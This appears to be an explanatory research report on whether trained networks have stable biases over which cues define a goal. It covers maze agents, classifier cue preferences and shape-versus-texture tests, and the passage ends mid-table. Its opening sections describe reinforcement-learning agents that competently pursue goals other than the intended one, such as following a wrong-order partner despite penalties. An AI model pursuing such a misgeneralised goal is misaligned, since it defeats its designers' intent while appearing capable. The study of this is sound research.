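# Whether learned agents have stable inductive biases over which cues define a goal

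## Goals that training leaves undetermined, and what a stable bias would be

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward when it does what its designers want. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The designers specify the goal only through the reward. If two different goals would have earned the same reward throughout training, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent pursues afterwards.

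In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in randomly generated mazes, rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each one. Seeking yellow things and seeking lines would both have earned a perfect record in training. They then tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line but no yellow line, where the first goal should lead it to the gem and the second to the red line. The agent usually went to the gem, though later work found that the choice can depend on the colours in the test and on chance elements of the training run.

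Colour and shape are both cues in this experiment. A cue, called a "feature" in many papers, is a property that an agent could use to identify its goal, or that a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) could use to identify the right label. The maze with the gem and the red line is a conflict test, because cues that always went together in training now point to different choices. Such a test is out-of-distribution, or unlike the situations the agent met in training.

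The agent's input is a grid of pixels, not a list of objects. Each pixel has three numbers between 0 and 255, for the strength of red, green and blue. Yellow is encoded as high red and green values with no blue, rather than by a number of its own, a point Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) stress in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, their repetition of the experiment. Training also involves chance, in the network's starting weights and in the particular mazes that come up. A single number, the random seed, fixes both, so two runs of the same code with different seeds produce two different networks.

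### A wrong goal or a lost skill

Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit, in a new situation, of a goal other than the intended one, which distinguishes it from a loss of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a three-dimensional world whose task is to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's visual input upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This was a loss of capability and reveals nothing about the agent's goals. When they replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still moved skilfully around the obstacles to follow it, even as it accumulated penalties.

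In the yellow line example, walking to the gem is goal misgeneralisation if the designers meant lines, but a success if they meant yellow things. Langosco and colleagues make their claim conditional on the designers' intention. That intention hardly matters to which cue the agent follows, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study the wider problem of goal generalisation, or what an agent will pursue in new surroundings given how it was trained.

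The two 2022 papers formalise goal misgeneralisation differently. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path through the test environment is if a goal-directed agent produced it, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable it is if a program that optimises nothing produced it. If the path is more probable under the first explanation but the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralised. Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning and also require that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would get it there. They define a goal as a task that the behaviour can be read as performing well, so a goal need not exist inside the network, and more than one may fit the same behaviour.

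Experimenters record skill and preference separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measure preference by how often an agent reaches one object before the other, and skill by how many steps it needs. In their small mazes, a trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object and a randomly moving one takes about 96. An agent that is indifferent between the gem and the line can produce the same even split as one that is wandering, but it reaches an object in far fewer steps.

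### What ambiguity proves on its own

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about ambiguous goals in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a paper mainly about how to train AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. The second goal diverges substantially from the first if, in some other situation, every policy that is best for the second does very badly by the first. When an environment is ambiguous between two such goals, a training procedure that may output any agent that is fully competent in training may output one that misgeneralises.

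The proof uses an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere. In training, its behaviour is also perfect by the standard of the intended goal, so the procedure has no basis for rejecting it. In the divergent situation, it fails by that standard while still competently pursuing the second goal.

Few training environments are as fully ambiguous as the maze with the yellow line. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where a few training mazes do separate the goals. In its example, a mouse searches for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns nearly as much reward as "go to the cheese". The paper calls a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. Training in such a maze never discourages a policy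 that is optimal for the wrong goal.

Let α be the share of training mazes that distinguish the goals, and scale the total reward in each maze to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing in the non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. Training never optimises perfectly, so suppose that it can produce any policy that scores within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, these policies can include one with the wrong goal. If a share β of the mazes distinguishes the goals after training, and the policy can lose more than C in each of them, its average loss can exceed βC. For the yellow line, no training maze distinguished the goals, so α is zero and even perfect optimisation would not determine which goal the policy learns.

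Both results concern which goals training could produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterise what can happen "rather than modeling inductive bias", and the lemma of Friedl and colleagues assumes that training might output any competent agent. A real training procedure may strongly favour some of these agents over others. If some property of the network led it to the intended goal in 999 runs out of 1,000, the lemma could still apply, but the practical risk would be small. Experiments are needed to measure how often training produces each of the permitted goals.

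### Luck and inductive bias

Undetermined goals are a case of underspecification, in which several solutions fit the training data or reward but behave differently in other situations. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source that the developers set aside for testing).

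D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the training data favour the wrong cue. In one collection of medical images, doctors had drawn surgical ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous, so a diagnostic network gained accuracy by using the ink. Such a defect should appear in every run on the same data. Under underspecification, the data permit the wrong cue but don't favour it, so repeated runs can differ. To look for that variation, D'Amour and colleagues retrained systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, making changes that didn't affect each system's ordinary test score, such as using a new random seed. They then applied stress tests, which are evaluations that each probe one aspect of behaviour, and found evidence of underspecification in all four fields.

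When several solutions fit the training data equally well, luck and inductive bias determine which one is learned. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure favour one of these solutions over the others. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trace it to the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method.

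A network's architecture can determine which cue it learns from the same images and labels, as a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues shows. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons, which were smaller, were always in the other two corners. A network could have solved the task by shape, by number of white pixels or by location. Theirs used location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. It was fully connected, meaning that each unit in one layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. They note that a convolutional network, which passes the same small filters over the whole image, could not have used location.

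Shah and colleagues say that the function training finds depends on both the model's inductive biases and random effects such as the initial weights. Langosco and colleagues mainly emphasize inductive bias. They expected agents to pick up substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that bring reward more often. If they are right, retraining should produce much the same preference each time, but if random effects matter more, the preference should vary between runs.

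### Stable against a new seed

The word "stable" means little unless we specify which change a preference should persist through. The smallest such change is a new random seed, which leaves everything the designers chose the same.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. The copies were also tested on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. BERT belongs to an earlier generation, and the figures do not carry over to present models, but they show that near-identical scores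 in training conditions do not guarantee near-identical behaviour outside them.

An average over many agents can hide this kind of spread. Suppose we run two training procedures with 100 seeds each and test every agent many times on the yellow gem and the red line. In case A, each agent picks the gem, the colour match, in 70% of trials. In case B, 70 agents always pick the gem and 30 always pick the line. The mean share of gem choices is 70% in both cases, but the standard deviation between agents is 0 in case A and √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46, in case B. The variance across all pooled trials is 0.21 in both cases, but it lies entirely within agents in case A and entirely between them in case B.

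Suppose a researcher trains only one agent. In both cases, the probability that it chooses colour on a single trial is 0.7. More trials give a precise estimate of that agent's own p (after 1,000 of them the standard error is below 0.02), but they carry no information about the spread between agents. If the agent chooses colour 700 times in 1,000, the record fits case A, but it fits a procedure whose agents range from 40% to 100% equally well. If the agent chooses colour every time, the record fits case B, but also a procedure whose agents all seek colour. A researcher could tell A from B by testing one agent well only if they knew that no other case was possible, which nobody studying a real procedure knows.

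Agreement among a few seeds does little to rule out case B, where three agents will all be colour-seekers with probability 0.7³, about 34%, and five with probability about 17%. The probability drops below 3% only with ten agents. Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour in their experiments as consistent across multiple random seeds, but how much that rules out depends on the number of seeds.

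In case A, a developer can test any agent from the procedure to learn what the next one will do. In case B, such tests give only the odds, so the developer has to test the specific agent they plan to use. Ramanauskas and Şimşek similarly warn, based on their own runs, that an explanation of behaviour may be true of one trained network and fail after retraining with a new seed.

### "Colour" is the experimenter's word

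A preference that survives every seed can still disappear when the objects change. In the simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek each object has a pure colour, so every channel is either fully on or fully off:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

Suppose that all 100 seeds produce agents that find their goal by the green channel alone, and that the background is black. Given a yellow gem and a red line, every agent picks the gem, because the red line is invisible in that channel. The experimenter records a preference for colour over shape that is perfectly stable across seeds. The experimenter then replaces the red line with a green one. The gem and the line are now equally bright in the green channel, so the preference for "colour" disappears, even though the green line isn't yellow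 either. The same agents were responding to the green channel all along, not to yellow, and "colour over shape" described their choices only for the first pair of objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that reliance on particular channels explains part of the original result with the yellow line.

An apparent preference of this sort is an artefact because it comes from a detail of the rendering, the test or a single run, and disappears when that detail changes. The hypothetical agents do have a regular bias towards the green channel, and the artefact is in how the experimenter described that bias.

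The same problem arises in animal psychology. Geirhos and colleagues, citing a personal communication, describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision, but they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The mistake was to assume that an animal that solves a task as a human would must be using the same cue. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same caution with networks, and would credit one with a high-level ability only when no simpler cue explains its score.

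No test can vary every cue, so some doubt always remains. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in a platform game where the reward, a coin, was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running right. They described its goal as moving right, but acknowledged that it might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall. It took further experiments to support the first explanation over the second. Claims that an agent is biased towards shape or colour likewise need testing with other shapes, colours and backgrounds.

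### Other networks, other tests, further training

A preference may also be specific to one kind of network or training algorithm. Brown and Young found that shape guided their maze agents more strongly than colour did, the reverse of the main result with the yellow line, even though both studies used the PPO algorithm. The objects and the mazes differed, and either difference could account for the reversal. Brown and Young attribute their result to the biases of convolutional networks, which is plausible, but they trained only one architecture, so they could not test this explanation.

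Researchers can also vary the format of the test. Brown and Young define preference by placing two objects in a maze, running 100 episodes, and recording how often the agent reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither within 200 steps. This measures a choice between two objects, but it doesn't show what the agent would do with either one alone. An agent might choose the gem over the line when both are present and still walk to the line every time it appears alone. A researcher who tested only single objects would then report no preference.

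The last kind of change is more training. Developers often train a system in several stages, and the full sequence is its training pipeline. A cue's saliency is how strongly it drives generalisation after training on a goal that has it, while its persistence is whether a learned preference for it survives training on a different goal. A cue could be highly salient after one stage, yet the preference for it could disappear after the next. In Brown and Young's agents, early preferences did outlast a second stage. This is an instance of path dependence, which means that the final model's behaviour depends on the details and order of its training.

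No single experiment varies all of these at once. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents, enough to study variation across seeds, but they used one network design in mazes five squares across, with no second stage of training. Brown and Young covered more than 100 pipelines and 276 pairs of objects, with one seed per agent. They argue that symmetries among so many pipelines serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is reasonable for averages over the whole collection, but it is weaker support for a claim about any particular pipeline, because the one agent they trained could have come from case A or case B.

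## Which cues image classifiers pick up, and why

An image classifier answers each image with a single label, so researchers can run thousands of conflict tests on one network and retrain it many times with little compute. Much of the controlled evidence on cue preferences therefore comes from classifiers. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than current ones.

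### Four cues that predict the label equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which colour, shape, scale and orientation predicted the label equally well. They started from DSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes on a black background, and added colour. They limited each cue to three values, one per class, and kept only the images in which all four cues indicated the same class. Class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 medium-sized blue ellipses and class 3 large green triangles, each with its own range of angles. Other properties, such as position, varied at random.

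The test images contain the other combinations. If the network labels a small blue triangle as class 1, it has followed scale, while class 2 would point to colour and class 3 to shape. Scimeca and colleagues computed an accuracy score for each cue over all combinations, counting the class that cue indicates as correct. A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because colour and any other cue indicate the same class in a third of the combinations.

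One study trained three kinds of network from ten random initialisations each. In the fully connected network and the vision transformer (which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate), colour scored nearly 100% and the other cues stayed at about a third. Colour also scored highest in ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, but by a smaller margin. ResNet20 picked up scale, shape and orientation too, in that order.

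Scimeca and colleagues also removed colour from the predictive cues, because a dominant cue can hide the ranking of the others. Scale then became dominant, and the ranking of the remaining cues did not change. The ranking varied little between initialisations, but it was measured only on images drawn one way, in white, red, green and blue.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, where the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The networks classified new faces perfectly when the three cues agreed, yet the three cues together could not account for that accuracy. They suspect that the networks were also using an unlabelled cue. If so, the ranking may omit an important cue.

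### Shape preferences learned from labels

Four years earlier, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had found that Inception matched objects by shape more often than by colour. Inception is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In each trial, the researchers showed it an unfamiliar object and two labelled images, one that matched the object in shape and one that matched it in colour. The object received the label of the image that produced more similar activity near the network's output. The shape match won 68% of trials on 50 sets of photographs from child psychology experiments, and 97% on 30 sets that the researchers collected from the web.

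Ritter and colleagues trained Inception with 15 seeds, and every network developed a shape bias. The mean bias was 0.628 (standard deviation 0.049) on the psychology photographs and 0.958 (standard deviation 0.037) on the others. They describe this variation as large, but one standard deviation is only two or three trials out of 50 on the first set and about one out of 30 on the second. Only the strength of the bias varied between seeds, not its direction, and the networks' nearly identical classification accuracy did not predict that strength.

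The bias varied more during training. On the psychology photographs, its mean rose from 0.448 near the start, a slight preference for colour, to 0.628 at the end, and the bias of individual networks fluctuated by up to three standard deviations. The measured preference can therefore depend on when training stops. A shape bias can also pass from one component to another. When Ritter and colleagues trained a second network on top of a fixed Inception network, the second network acquired the Inception network's shape bias and kept it.

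In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) tested how much data a neural network needs to develop a shape bias. They labelled artificial objects by shape alone and varied colour and texture at random. Their first network was fully connected, with 20 binary inputs for each cue. In each test, it was given an object with a new shape, colour and texture, and chose among three others that each matched the object on one cue. Before training, it chose the shape match 35% of the time, the colour match 33% and the texture match 32%. After training on three examples in each of four categories, it chose the shape match 80% of the time. A convolutional network trained on images reached 75% after six examples in each of eight categories.

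These figures are averages over ten seeds, and Feinman and Lake do not report the spread, so we cannot tell how much individual networks differed. Feinman and Lake call the result an inductive bias because it guides how the trained network treats new objects. Under the definitions used in this report, it is a learned preference, because the labels ruled out colour and texture during training.

### Data, architecture or task

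The training data probably explain most of the disagreement. When Feinman and Lake labelled the same kind of images by colour instead of shape, the same convolutional design developed a colour bias. ImageNet's labels may have encouraged a shape bias, as Feinman and Lake's shape labels did, because a chair is called a chair whatever its colour. Ritter and colleagues attribute the shape bias partly to the statistics of ImageNet's labels and partly to the architecture.

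Colour was nevertheless easier to learn. The network trained on colour chose the colour match 73% of the time after six training images. The smallest shape-labelled sets that Feinman and Lake list as reaching 70% had 48 images. This fits the results of Scimeca and colleagues, who used labels that favoured neither cue.

Architecture is a weaker explanation. Inception and ResNet20 are both convolutional, yet Inception favoured shape and ResNet20 favoured colour. Fully connected networks also preferred either cue, depending on the labels. The form of the test may contribute to the difference, since Scimeca and colleagues used the label the network assigned, while the other two teams compared its internal activity. None of the three studies applied both tests to the same network.

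Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, also made cues equally predictive and found the same advantage for colour. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images in which two cues always went together, then trained a linear decoder to recover each cue from the network's upper layers. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape easier than texture. The decoder measures what the network represents, which need not match the label the network would choose when the cues conflict. Networks trained on ImageNet often follow texture over shape, although the outcome depends on how researchers construct the test images.

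How the input is encoded also matters. When Feinman and Lake drew texture over an object's colours, even an untrained network favoured shape, so they put texture in a separate fourth channel.

### When the preferred cue becomes unreliable

A preference between equally good cues may not persist when one becomes less reliable. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, tested this with small black-and-white images containing two cues of 27 pixels each. In one cue, the class determined whether scattered pixels were spread evenly or gathered in the centre or a corner. The other cue was a group of three symbols, each a plus or a cross, and the number of pluses indicated the class.

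A fully connected network with 100 hidden units, trained on both cues, classified 96.2% of images correctly when only the scatter was present. With only the symbols present, it scored 33.3%, which is chance. The same design reached 100% when trained on symbols alone, so it could use them.

Wolnitza and Dellen then gave 23% of the images a scatter from the wrong class. After training on these, the network scored 85.0% on symbols alone and 77.4% on scatter alone. A network with only ten hidden units also began to use the symbols, but it still scored higher on scatter (81.2%) than on symbols (73.3%). The network as well as the data therefore affects how unreliable a preferred cue must become before another overtakes it.

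### Simplicity and parameter volume

Scimeca and colleagues explain their ranking by how many settings of a network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, implement each solution. If far more settings use colour than orientation, training is more likely to end at one that uses colour. They connect this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Earlier theoretical work had argued that the probability p(f) of obtaining a function f from randomly chosen parameters obeys roughly

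p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Each additional unit of complexity lowers this ceiling by a factor of 2^a, so complex functions must be rare.

Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues instead measured the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue with under 1% training error. They also examined the loss surface, which gives the network's error at every setting of its parameters. To find solutions based on less favoured cues, they trained networks on images with all combinations of properties, labelled by the cue in question. The surface was wide and flat around colour solutions and narrow and steep around orientation solutions.

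To estimate how large a region leads to each solution, they shifted a trained network's parameters by increasing distances, retrained it, and recorded when its preference changed. They call this region the basin of attraction. The two measures give slightly different rankings:

| Cue | ResNet20's order of preference | Order of basin size | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
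| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

The complexity estimates rank the cues in the same order as the preferences, but ranking them by basin size swaps scale and shape. This counts against the volume explanation, because basin size is the more direct measure of volume. The exact match is also only modest evidence, because with four cues a random ordering would match one time in 24. Scimeca and colleagues also traced a path of near-zero error from a colour solution to an orientation solution. The preference for colour lasted almost to the orientation end, which does suggest that colour solutions are more abundant.

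The inequality alone doesn't fully support the explanation. It sets an upper limit on how common a function can be, so complex functions must be rare, but some simple functions may be rare too. It also applies to parameters drawn at random, whereas training adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss.

The simplicity argument also applies to goals. Among the goals that earn full reward, training would by default produce the one simplest for the network to compute, much as Langosco and colleagues expected. For the yellow line, the argument predicts a yellow-seeking agent only if yellow is simpler than a diagonal line for that network to compute from its input, and how simple "seek yellow" sounds in English is a poor guide to that. The parameter counts above come from images with separate colour channels, and another encoding could change them.

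### Speed of learning

Wolnitza and Dellen propose that training settles on whichever adequate solution it reaches first. Their networks needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the scatter alone and 849 to learn the symbols alone. With both cues present, training converged after about 46 passes, long before a network would normally learn the symbols.

This gap is consistent with their proposal, but it also limits the experiment. Wolnitza and Dellen stopped each run once it had converged, so the networks given both cues never trained for as long as it took to learn the symbols alone. They also define a cue's complexity by the number of training steps it takes to learn, so it is circular to say that networks learn the scatter faster because it is less complex.

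Hermann and Lampinen avoid the circularity by measuring cues before training. In an untrained AlexNet, their decoder recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. The same order appeared after training on pairs of equally predictive cues. A random network already carries usable information about its input, so training may amplify the cue that is easiest to decode.

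They tested this idea further with strings of 32 binary inputs. A network could read the easy cue with a single linear layer, but the hard cue required a nonlinear calculation, such as checking whether two inputs differ. The hard cue's agreement with the label was fixed at 90%. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue agreed with the label only 80% of the time.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) also links biases in what networks represent to feature complexity and learning order, using colours, textures and shapes adapted from Hermann and Lampinen. Whatever makes a cue easy to read from an untrained network could produce both the fast learning and the final preference, so these links do not establish that learning speed causes the preference.

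### Availability and predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. For each training example, they drew two numbers, one per cue, and set the probability that each number's sign matched the label. They multiplied each number by a scale factor and placed it along its own direction in a 100-dimensional input. A larger factor made the cue more available without making it more predictive.

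They compared each network's reliance on the more available cue with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data, because some reliance on a weaker cue can be optimal when the two are correlated. When both cues were 90% predictive, networks relied too heavily on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they relied more on it than on the other cue even when it was less predictive. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and greater depth increased it.

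Hermann and colleagues also derive the effect for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Let a be a cue's scale and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, which is larger for more predictive cues. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ. For cues that are 90% and 85% predictive, μ is about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive cue dominates once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the other.

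The derivation gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size. It uses an approximate formula for the network and assumes small variation within each class. The two sensitivities first differ in a ninth derivative. The depth experiments used a scale ratio of 64, far above the theoretical threshold.

In images, an object's size can serve as scale. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet18, another convolutional network, on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was one cue. The network relied too heavily on the circle when the circle was larger, even if the circle's colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water, they found that shrinking the background or removing its colour improved networks' accuracy on birds whose background pointed to the wrong label.

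Size explains the preference for colour less convincingly in DSprites, where colour and shape belong to the same object. The number of nonlinear steps needed to recover each cue seems more relevant. Feinman and Lake point out that a network can identify a colour from a single pixel but must combine many pixels to identify a shape.

Explaining a model's preference for a cue by the cue's availability can also be circular. Hermann and colleagues define availability by the factors that make a model use a cue more than statistics alone would predict, so it explains a preference only when researchers set or measure those factors independently, as in the experiments with scale and size. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that independent measurement can be difficult. Its measure of availability rose when a cue became more strongly correlated with the label, so it did not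 separate availability from predictivity. When the data contained several misleading cues, the measure could also miss one that the network learned later.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation offers a reason why a network might never learn the second cue, which the explanations above leave unclear. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent cues slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a more general theory of competition between cues.

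Classifiers usually learn by reducing cross-entropy, a measure of error that is small when the network confidently gives the correct label. With two classes, let m be the network's score in favour of the correct one. The error on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the learning signal from that example has size 1/(1 + e^m). This is 0.5 when m is 0 and about 0.007 when m is 5. If colour alone raises m to 5, the signal is little more than 1% of its size at m = 0, and almost no error remains for the network to reduce by learning about shape.

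Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two curved groups of points. When a straight line could not separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a small shift, the horizontal coordinate alone was enough to separate them, and the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, another optimisation algorithm and several standard forms of regularisation (penalties or noise that discourage overfitting) did not restore the curved boundary.

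They also prove a version of the effect. Suppose two cues have strengths s₁ > s₂, and learning one affects the other. If z₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker cue, then dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0, so strengthening the stronger cue reduces the response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, two cues and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters.

If overconfidence limits how much a network learns from the second cue, penalising large output scores should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tested such a penalty on handwritten digits in two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The digits' colours usually matched the group in training and usually contradicted it in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% under standard training to 68.4%. The penalised network scored only 9.4% on blank coloured images, well below chance, so it had still learned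 colour, but it had also learned the digits' shapes, as the theory predicts.

In this experiment, however, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour matched 80% or 90%, depending on the part of the training data. The experiment therefore does not show which cue a classifier picks up when both are equally predictive. Pezeshki and colleagues also caution that they tuned every method with access to the test conditions, which developers would not normally have.

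Gradient starvation explains how one cue suppresses another, but not what makes a cue strong. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this theory combines predictivity with availability, the two properties they try to separate. The proof also depends on cross-entropy loss and fixed labels, so it does not cover maze agents, which learn from rewards and whose own behaviour determines which images they see.

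## When the test itself produces the preference

The best-known evidence that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than shape comes from one set of 1,280 images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the set as a conflict test for convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A typical image combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. The set became the standard way to measure shape bias, but since 2025 several papers have disputed what it measures. Most of their objections apply to any conflict test, including the ones researchers run on maze agents.

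### Building the conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. For animals, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. Bottles and clocks have no such distinctive surface, so their texture photographs showed many bottles or many clocks side by side. The researchers kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly.

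A style-transfer algorithm then combined the photographs in pairs, keeping the layout of the object in one and imposing the local texture patterns of the other. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of categories. Shape and texture came from the same category in 80 of these images and conflicted in the other 1,200. Silhouettes and line drawings would have isolated shape more simply, but the networks did much worse than people on both, perhaps because such pictures look so unlike the training photographs.

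Ten people saw each conflict image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The score for people and networks alike was

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of images assigned to the category of the shape, and N_texture the number assigned to the category of the texture. Answers that name any other category drop out. People scored 95.9%. The networks, all designs from 2012 to 2015, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). This went against the common view that such networks recognise objects by their overall form. It doesn't contradict the shape bias that Ritter and colleagues had found in Inception, because their test set shape against colour.

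Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. They concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

### Equal scores from unequal networks

The formula ignores how often a network recognises either cue, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out. Suppose we test three networks on 1,000 conflict images each, and test the third again after further training:

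| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 900 | 80% |
| B | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% |
| C, before | 400 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| C, after | 200 | 50 | 750 | 80% |

A and B get the same score, although A recognises neither cue in 90% of the images. C's shape bias rises by 30 points even though its recognition of shape falls by half, because its recognition of texture falls even further. A's score is also less certain than B's, with a standard error of 4 percentage points against about 1.3 if we treat the images as independent.

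Real results can resemble network A's. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. When Kim and colleagues let a range of CNNs choose among all their labels, the top answer matched the shape on an average of 4% of the images and the texture on 21%.

The usual scoring uses only a subset of labels, which can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and "rabbit" is not in the subset, the scorer records "cat". This hardly matters for the standard ResNet-50, whose shape bias is 18% with all labels and 22% with the subset.

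### What else the texture carries

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test images. The texture cue also carries colour and local shape. A clock "texture" is made of small clocks, so a network that answers "clock" may well be recognising the shape of a clock. The texture also fills the background, while the shape appears only once. Since a CNN pools evidence across the image, this gives texture an advantage, much like the one the larger of two objects had in Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues' experiments.

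Their third complaint concerns the people. The icons on the response screen were themselves silhouettes, which may have drawn unsure participants towards the shape.

Kim and colleagues tested how visible the two cues are by asking 22 people to name both in each conflict image. The participants identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. They also agreed with each other much more about shape (0.73) than about texture (0.29), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the original participants may therefore have chosen the shape because they couldn't make out the texture.

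One objection would remain even with better images. A conflict between cues measures relative preference but gives little information about reliance, or how much ordinary recognition depends on a cue. For example, a network might recognise a cat equally well from its fur or its outline, but follow the fur whenever the two disagree. Its shape bias would be zero, yet removing the fur texture from every photograph would not reduce its accuracy.

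### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance on each cue by suppressing one at a time in ordinary photographs and recording how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. They tested 12 networks and 20 people on 800 photographs in 16 categories. This time the people chose from written category names and could answer "not clear".

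The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and four of the networks kept. CLIP, the last of them, learned from images paired with text.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
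| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

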